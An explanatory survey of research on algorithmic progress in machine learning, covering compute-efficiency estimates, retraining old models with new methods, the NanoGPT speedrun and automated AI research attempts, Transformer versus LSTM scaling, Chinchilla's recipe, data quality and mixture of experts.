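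One comparison suggests that Ho's group overestimated the rate of progress. The group had estimated from published models that the exponent β, which measures how much additional training text helps, was 0.04. In experiments that trained models of different sizes with the same method, β was about 0.37. The rate of progress is a ratio with β in the denominator, so correcting β alone would make progress nine times slower and lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two numbers could differ for many other reasons. Ho's group had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in its data.

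### Newer and faster estimates

The tests of the 2024 study measure how well a model predicts text, which says little about whether it can write a program or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks for such abilities are a poor ruler over many years, because old models score almost nothing on the hard ones and new models score almost full marks on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model m gets a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and the predicted score is

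score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If s is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% if its capability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, although the two models differ far too much for most single tests to measure both.

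One estimate using this scale is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Two other calculations on the same data gave factors of 10 and 20.

In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model appears. His median estimate was 16-fold a year, and his overall guess after weighing other evidence was 20-fold. The table converts the halving times from earlier studies into yearly factors.

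| Estimate | Fixed result | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 times | 1.4–10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Capability of an existing model | 20 times | 2–200 |

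A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter found that the error ranges of such estimates for language models run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, who had worked on the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating. With updated data, the 2024 study's range widened to between 1.5 and 64. Studies that draw a line through the few models at one level of capability can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply a fall of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

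The newsletter also questions what the fast estimates measure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers with broadly similar designs. The author suspects most of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT.

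If better text explains most of the fall, the fall is weak evidence for advances that needed no new data. The 2024 study can't separate the effect of cleaner text from that of better methods. Some of the newer studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress, so the review leaves open whether data accounts for everything.

### Which ideas, and whether they needed growing compute

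In these regressions, the date reflects everything that changed from year to year, including designs, optimizers, data and how carefully developers tuned their models. To isolate the effect of one idea, Ho and colleagues compared the 103 Transformers in their data with the 127 other models. They estimated that using a Transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute, or about two years of average progress. The 95% range was 3.3 to 46 times, and an estimate for an idea with fewer examples would be even less certain.

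Hernandez and Brown attribute their 44-fold gain to sparser connections between layers, batch normalization, residual connections, automated architecture search and a better choice of model size. They ran only a few ablations, and in one, ShuffleNet failed to learn without batch normalization. The separate reductions can't simply be multiplied, because the 14-fold reduction usually quoted for batch normalization and GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold reduction would alone give a gain of about 60-fold, more than the 44-fold total.

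It is even harder to tell what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. The 2024 formula would predict the same halving every 8.4 months, because it makes progress depend only on time. But the compute used for the largest training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, and Ho's group notes that larger runs and better methods arrived together. The data contain no period in which researchers kept looking for ideas while their compute stayed constant. Some of the ideas also took compute to find. EfficientNet came from an automated search through many designs, and the 44-fold figure covers only the final training run.

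Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. One is to find an event that changed how much compute laboratories had but not how good their methods were. The other is to run experiments in which the researchers decide how much compute each method gets.

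## Old systems retrained with new methods, and old methods retuned

Controlled experiments keep the chips or the data fixed and change only the method. Some researchers have retrained old systems with newer techniques. Others have tuned old methods as carefully as new ones, which made some reported advances disappear.

### A digit recognizer from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt it in 2022. The network has 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels in 23 passes. Training requires roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

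The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy took the same number of digits from MNIST and shrank them to the original size. His copy of the network misclassified 4.09% of the 2,007 test images, compared with the 5.00% LeCun's group reported. He then added later techniques one at a time, keeping each one.

| Change, on top of those above it | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
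| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, and a simpler non-linear operation (ReLU) | 80 | 1.59% |

The cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the right label a low probability, brought the training error to zero but slightly raised the test error. The network was memorising its few examples, so techniques that prevent overfitting helped most. Dropout does this by setting randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training. Shifting the images creates new examples from old ones, which partly substitutes for more data.

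Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or any new images. They needed more compute, because 80 passes would have taken the 1989 workstation at least ten days. But Karpathy found that extra passes did little for the original method, so LeCun's group could not have achieved the same improvement just by training longer.

More data also helped. Trained on 50,000 images for 100 passes, the 1989 method reached 2.74% error. That run took about 30 times as much compute as the original and nine times as much as the improved method on 7,291 images, which had a lower error. Combining the improved method with the larger dataset reduced the error to 1.25%. Averaged over the order of the two changes (the Shapley rule), the methods account for 2.0 of the 2.8 percentage points gained and the data for 0.8.

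After that, Karpathy found no more easy gains. Weight normalization didn't help, and an image Transformer of similar size did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that further progress would probably need a larger network, which in 1989 would soon have required a bigger computer. In his view, residual connections and normalization matter mainly in much larger networks.

### A 2015 network with a 2021 recipe

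In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou retrained the 50-layer residual network on the same ImageNet images and changed only the training recipe. The usual recipe, with about 90 passes through the images, gives an accuracy of about 76% when the network is tested on one crop of each test image. The lower error that He's group reported in 2015 came from averaging over ten crops. The new recipe blends pairs of training images, distorts them at random, skips random blocks of the network during training, and uses a different loss function and an optimizer related to Adam.

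| Recipe | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | About 90 | About 76% |
| New, short | 100 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 80.4% |

The long version used more than six times the usual compute, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. The short version comes closer because it gained about two points with less compute than the usual recipe. It trained on images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which roughly halves the arithmetic per image.

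Wightman and his co-authors also found that the training recipe could determine whether the residual network or an image Transformer of similar size scored higher. Researchers who train a new design with a 2021 recipe but compare it with the baseline's 2015 score therefore credit the design with gains that came from the recipe.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Jordan (2024) turned this kind of experiment into a public contest, *Modded-NanoGPT*. Entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its validation loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28, and the fastest training time wins. In May 2024, Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, set the target loss and the starting time of 45 minutes.

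Entrants may change the network, the optimizer and the software, but not the stream of training or validation text. One entry took 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record at the time, but did not count because it split the text into different tokens. Because results vary between runs, entrants must also show at a significance level of 1% that their average loss meets the target.

By the end of January 2025, 21 records had brought the contest's best time down to 2.9 minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records by March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. In June 2026 the record was 77.5 seconds (1.29 minutes), according to *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, an announcement from Recursive, a company that works on automating AI research.

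These are the five largest steps among the first 21 records.

| Change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Padded embeddings, a different non-linear operation, output layers that start at zero, normalization inside attention | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Tuned learning rate, newer encoding of word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 |
| FlexAttention, a software tool that lets each token attend to only part of the text | 7.2 → 5.0 | 1.43 |
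| Extra skip connections, gradual increase in momentum, limit on extreme outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 |

These five multiply to a factor of 5. The second row includes tuning the learning rate, which is not a new idea. Progress then slowed, and the 56 records after January 2025 together halved the time.

Most of the gain came from learning more from each token. The first program trained on 10 billion tokens, and the record program of early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion, 14 times fewer, while the time fell 15-fold. *Modded-NanoGPT* keeps the chips fixed but not the software, so some gains come from faster execution. Upgrading PyTorch alone cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes a small share of the total gain to faster execution and nearly all of it to fewer operations. Faster execution seems to matter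 more in some later records. In a rough tally of changes from 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 9 of the 28 seconds saved to engineering.

The formula C = 6ND gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the first program and 5 × 10¹⁷ for the one from early 2025. Eight chips that each sustain 10¹² operations a second, like those in the estimate for the 152-layer residual network, would need 11 days for the first and less than a day for the second, so the methods would have been useful on much older machines.

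Much of the 31-fold speed-up came from catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea, with help from an AI model. Ideas that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented gave 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records introduced new ideas. METR also cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, that extend the comparison back to the original GPT-2 of 2019. In both, the operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, well below the 2.7 that Ho's group had estimated from published models.

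Jordan accepts that some of the tricks, such as the limit on extreme outputs, are unlikely to work at scale. His evidence that the rest might comes from October 2024, when the speedrun program was scaled up twelvefold to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, for $233 instead of the $576 that Karpathy's program needed. The gain persisted at the larger size but seems to have shrunk, from a more than threefold speedup over the small version's baseline at the time to a 2.5-fold saving.

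### Automated attempts on fixed hardware

A short training run with a single score suits automated search. In March 2026, Karpathy (2026) published autoresearch, in which an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) tries to improve a small language-model training program. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats. Recursive reported that its own system lowered the best loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text, equivalent to reaching the old loss 1.3 times as fast. On the nanoGPT speedrun, where people had already searched for improvements for two years, the company cut the time by less than 3%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

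The largest speed-ups come from a different kind of test, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't predict what a real training run would gain. Comparisons between models, or between a model and a person, are more informative.

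In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents on a version of the speedrun that fixes the network and the data and lets entrants change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

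A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 18 models in 153 runs of up to eight days, without internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the best human result of 2,600. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully, repeating doubtful results with several random starts and returning to rejected ideas after other settings had changed.

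The score counts steps, not time, so an optimizer that does much more work per step can score better even if it takes longer. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising, so the best results partly reflect luck. The experiments still suggest that combining and adjusting known methods can yield gains on a fixed task without new hardware or data, although the search took a great deal of compute.

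### When the old method gets equal tuning

A neural network's designers choose many settings before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the strength of dropout. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom suspected that newer language models were beating the LSTM partly because the newer models' inventors had chosen these settings more carefully. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), they tuned the LSTM and two newer designs with Google's automatic tuning service.

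On the Penn Treebank text collection, the tuned LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3, beating the 65.4 and 62.4 originally reported for the two newer designs. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 58.3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 58 equally likely words. The record therefore improved without a new design, and the improvement would count as progress in methods in a regression on published Penn Treebank scores.

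In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network. They gave every version the same architecture and tested it with 100 random settings on each of four image collections. Most versions reached similar FID scores, and none consistently beat the one Goodfellow's group had proposed in 2014. Lucic's group concluded that more tuning and repeated runs could explain improvements that papers had attributed to new algorithms.

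The gap between claims and results was larger in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images, such as photographs of the same bird species, close together. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim noted in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) that papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. Some of these papers compared a new method on a stronger network with an old method on a weaker one, or used the test images to decide when to stop training. With the same network and tuning procedure, the newest methods were only slightly better than the old.

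Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google found much the same for language models in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They tested many published changes to the Transformer in the same codebase, and most did not meaningfully improve performance. A few helped, including a gated feed-forward network that many later models use. However, they mostly kept the standard Transformer's settings, so some variants might have done better if tuned separately.

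### How tuning turns compute into an apparent idea

Suppose, as an invented example, that a method's accuracy depends on its settings, and that random settings give accuracies in a bell-shaped curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of two points. A researcher who tries more settings and reports the best result gets a higher number.

| Settings tried | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
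| 10 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% |

Now suppose that a researcher renames the method and presents it as new. With ten trials for the "old" method and a hundred for the "new" one, the "new" method scores about two points higher, although the two are identical. Papers usually report only the compute of the final run, which is the same for both, so the ninety extra runs go unreported and the gain seems to come from a better method. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because people naturally spend more time on their own method and often copy the baseline's score from an older paper.

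Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials removes the bias. Lucic and colleagues also compared the best expected score at several budgets, since a method that does well after five trials is more useful than one that needs five hundred. Needing less tuning was part of the case for Adam and batch normalization.

The bias can also work against new ideas. In its first experiment, Prime Intellect found that the agents often tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and dropped it when it did badly. The company was not convinced that all the rejected ideas deserved to be dropped. Testing many ideas at once can easily favour the old method in this way.

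### Hindsight and scale

Karpathy knew which techniques to try on the 1989 network because other people had spent 33 years finding them, often on much faster machines. Even if LeCun's group had thought of them, testing them would have been slow. Thirty trials of the original run take 45 minutes on Karpathy's laptop and would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. His experiment shows that better techniques would have worked on the old computer, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found them using that computer.

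Small experiments also can't show how a method behaves in large ones. Muon began in contests like the speedrun and went on to train models thousands of times larger, but a method that helps only at scale would never set a speedrun record. DeepSeek-V3 took about seven million times as much compute as the speedrun program of early 2025. If a method only matched the old one in the speedrun, but its advantage grew with the fourth root of the old method's compute, as in the example at the start, it would need about a fiftieth of the old method's compute at DeepSeek-V3's scale.

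## Experiments that separate algorithms, data and scale in language models

Researchers have trained old and new language models at several sizes to find out whether a method's gain grows with the size of the training run. Others have kept the compute fixed and changed the training text. Much of this work concerns the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, which was the most valuable single change of the past decade by several estimates.

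### Why the Transformer suits parallel chips

An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length running summary after each, so it can't process the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. A GPU can use some of its idle capacity by processing many texts at once, but the steps within each text must still run in order.

A Transformer uses attention to connect each token directly to all the earlier ones, instead of keeping a running summary. Because the whole training text is available from the start, the GPU can process all the tokens in a 1,000-token text at the same time. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. However, comparing every token with all the earlier ones takes more arithmetic on long texts.

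The compute-equivalent gain measures operations, not time, so it leaves out the Transformer's speed advantage, which exists only on hardware that does many calculations at once.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given translation performance by a factor of 20 to 50, based on results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French model had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a small Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. A larger Transformer matched a group of older models with about a fiftieth of their compute.

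### The same changes at two model sizes

The group then tested smaller changes itself, training GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters on a public collection of web pages. It trained each model for 50,000 steps and changed one method at a time. It measured the gain from each change as the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the same loss.

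| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating the numbers that attention compares | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values | 0.67 | 0.93 |
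| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues expected the first three methods to help at any scale and the last two only in large models. The results partly matched this expectation. Multi-query and sparse attention made the small model learn more slowly but barely slowed the larger one. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings helped both. The group concluded that language models could keep improving even if the supply of compute stopped growing.

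The label "compute-independent" doesn't fit the first three methods well, though. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so a developer with a large model might get little from them. The runs were also short. Sanderson's group notes that the larger model needs about 600,000 steps to converge, so the experiment mostly measured how fast models learn early in training.

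The reported gains for the last two methods also seem inconsistent with their losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a model that gets below the baseline's loss in the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are slightly less than 1.

### Single changes and combined changes

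Gundlach and colleagues tested a longer list of changes on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They reverted or replaced one component at a time, retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
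| Rotary embeddings instead of the original position encoding | 1.44 |
| Gated feed-forward network (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the efficiency gains from separate changes overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components (the feed-forward network, normalization, position encoding and schedule) to the style of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the step from the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

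They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a complete Model T because the other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test would overstate the modern engine's contribution. The size of the discrepancy depends on how it is measured, however. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes, while individual training curves give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. In Sanderson's small model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48.

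### How the Transformer's lead grows

To measure the effect of scale, Gundlach's group trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. It subtracted 1.9, its estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on this text, and fitted a scaling law to each family:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal, as in the invented example of the growing method, shows that the Transformer's gain in efficiency over the LSTM rises with the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at 4.4.

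Extending the lines to the compute of 2017 gives a gain of 77, compared with Sanderson's 20 to 50 and the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models. The 7.2 is an average over many scales and several kinds of older network.

Unlike the gain from the Transformer itself, the gains from other changes didn't grow with scale. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and a Transformer trained with gradient descent instead of AdamW had almost the same exponent. This suggests that four of the best-known improvements after 2017 together amount to a small constant factor.

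### From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's

One improvement came from dividing training compute differently, without changing the network's architecture. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C = 6ND), so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow in about equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Later work traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

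Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction was worth by treating Hoffmann's scaling law as true:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

One term depends on the model's size and the other on the amount of text, as in the formula that Ho's group used. Applying both recipes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget the group assigns to 2023, gives the following models.

| | Kaplan's recipe | Chinchilla's recipe |
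|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Loss from the model's size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Loss from the amount of text | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total above the floor of 1.69 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Kaplan's recipe gives a model that is far too large for the amount of text it is trained on. Chinchilla's recipe would reach the same loss, 0.53 above the floor, with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. The gain grows with scale above about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the two recipes coincide, and reaches about 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

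Ideas and data are hard to separate in this case. The only new thing was a formula, but following it requires almost nine times as much text. The web already contained that much, so developers probably didn't need a new source. The saving in practice may also have been smaller, because we don't know how many developers had followed Kaplan's recipe.

### The total by 2023 and the choice of baseline

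At 2023 compute levels, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's recipe gives an extrapolated gain of 352 times. Chinchilla's recipe multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of 3,360. The 2.6 is roughly the 1.33 for the post-2017 components multiplied by an assumed 2 for mixture of experts.

Because gains multiply, Gundlach's group uses logarithms, which add, to divide the credit. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithm of the total 3,360-fold gain, and Chinchilla's recipe for another 16%. Both changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total. The 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's group had extrapolated from published models. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small changes could explain the gap, as could an error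 in the exponents.

For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the group estimates that a decade of better methods helped only as much as using about 20 times the compute. That is less than the 32-fold improvement that chips would make in ten years if their efficiency doubled every two years.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. In the group's example, the lead of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers over the LSTM grows 63% a year, while their lead over ordinary Transformers stays the same. Their lead also grows over a third baseline, a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's recipe, because that recipe wastes more compute as budgets rise. The 63% rate reflects how much worse off a laboratory would be with LSTMs, but it doesn't mean that next year's models will beat this year's at equal compute.

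### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the formula C = 6ND. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so extrapolating to it magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and Chinchilla's recipe accounted for the largest share in every case.

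The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The 2026 ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930, twice the current figure. The share attributed to scale-dependent changes is more dependable, since it changed only from close to 90% to 88%.

The LSTM may have been a weak baseline. Gundlach's group tuned its learning rate at 11 sizes and checked that one layer did better than two, but took most other settings from the 2017 work of Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, which showed how much careful tuning can improve an LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, and the group accepts that better settings could shrink the gap or change the exponent.

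Newer recurrent networks also do much better than the plain LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernized LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a Transformer with the same compute. If that result holds up, the Transformer's large gain holds only against the LSTM of 2012, and a different series of ideas might have led to a similar improvement.

The experiments may also have put the Transformer at a disadvantage because the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which made attention's ability to look far back less useful. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared Transformers with modern recurrent models that, like an LSTM, keep a memory of fixed size. The recurrent models did as well or better on standard tests. But when 500 unrelated tokens separated a person's stated year of birth from the question, the recurrent models recalled the year 72 to 98% of the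 time, and the Transformers at least 99.5%. A comparison based only on loss or standard tests can miss this difference.

### Better text or better models

In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that could measure progress in data, unlike the experiments described so far, which used the same text for old and new models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection and one public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. They trained combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and picked the best model size for each. Loss on one text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

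At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 model recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. The gain from data was therefore about three times the gain from the model. These gains equal 51% and 24% a year, respectively.

Measured in compute, the two gains overlap a great deal. Multiplied together they would give a factor of about 44, but the researchers put the joint improvement at 57% a year, or a factor of about 15 over six years. The combined gain in Gundlach's ablations also fell well short of the product. The researchers nevertheless infer that the gains are mostly independent, because a linear formula that adds a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

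The researchers list several reasons for caution. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully chosen text, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to models are meant to make large runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory, and these help little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The scores were noisy, and the researchers tuned little besides the learning rate. The choice of tests also matters, since The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes program code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 collection on tests that consist mostly of general English.

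Most of the collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, so better data did not necessarily mean new data. The 2025 collection differs mainly in how its developers filtered it, partly with a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. If "without new data" means without a new source of text, much of the 12-fold gain would count as an advance in ideas, because filtering is a method.

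Before this experiment, one researcher had argued in an essay, from experience in the field and without detailed measurements, that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but are far better, and the researcher attributes the gap mainly to training text that matches the skills people test. Developers now also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. The essay proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new text, which is close to what the 2026 experiment did. But that experiment used filtered web pages, so it didn't test the expert-written material that the researcher stresses most.

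Better training text also helped in larger runs. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a web collection that Nvidia had filtered and partly rewritten with a language model. Nvidia had reported that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 3 and 7 points higher on standard tests than models trained on two other filtered collections. The largest runs took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times more than the 2026 experiment.

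Allen-Zhu's Canon layers modify the Transformer by mixing each token's values with those of the three tokens before it. At 8 billion parameters, they raised the average test score by 0.8 points and reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers matched Llama 3.1 8B on ten tests after about a fifteenth of the training. Most of that reduction probably came from the training text, since the model without Canon layers was only slightly worse. Part of it came from the compute already used to train the model that rewrote the text.

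Canon layers also show why a failed small test doesn't prove that a method depends on scale. In an earlier study of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, their benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random starts. In runs with a trillion tokens, they saved 25% of the tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion and 28% at 8 billion. The saving didn't clearly grow with model size, so the small experiment may have been too noisy to detect it. The training text also differed between the two studies, and Allen-Zhu can't say which difference made the gain visible.

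### The dispute over mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. They took this figure from earlier papers because the design is hard to test in very small models. Two studies that trained many mixture-of-experts models found a larger gain that grows with compute.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) reports over a hundred experiments with different sizes of expert. The researchers estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP is as good as a dense one trained with 20 times as much. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models and predicted that, at 10²² FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model would need less than a seventh of the computation of an equally good dense one. They tested this by comparing a model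 that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. After training on a trillion tokens each, the mixture-of-experts model had a lower loss and slightly better test scores, with about a seventh of the computation.

| Estimate | Gain over a dense Transformer | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most 2 | Assumed constant |
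| Sanderson and colleagues | 7–11 | Large models |
| Tian and colleagues | More than 7, growing | 10²² FLOP |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20, growing to more than 40 | 10²⁰ FLOP, 10²⁵ FLOP |

Sanderson's upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways. Krajewski's figure of 40 is an extrapolation, since the models had at most 3.7 billion parameters in total and were trained on at most 130 billion tokens. Tian's test is the best evidence for a large gain, because the group trained both models on the same trillion tokens.

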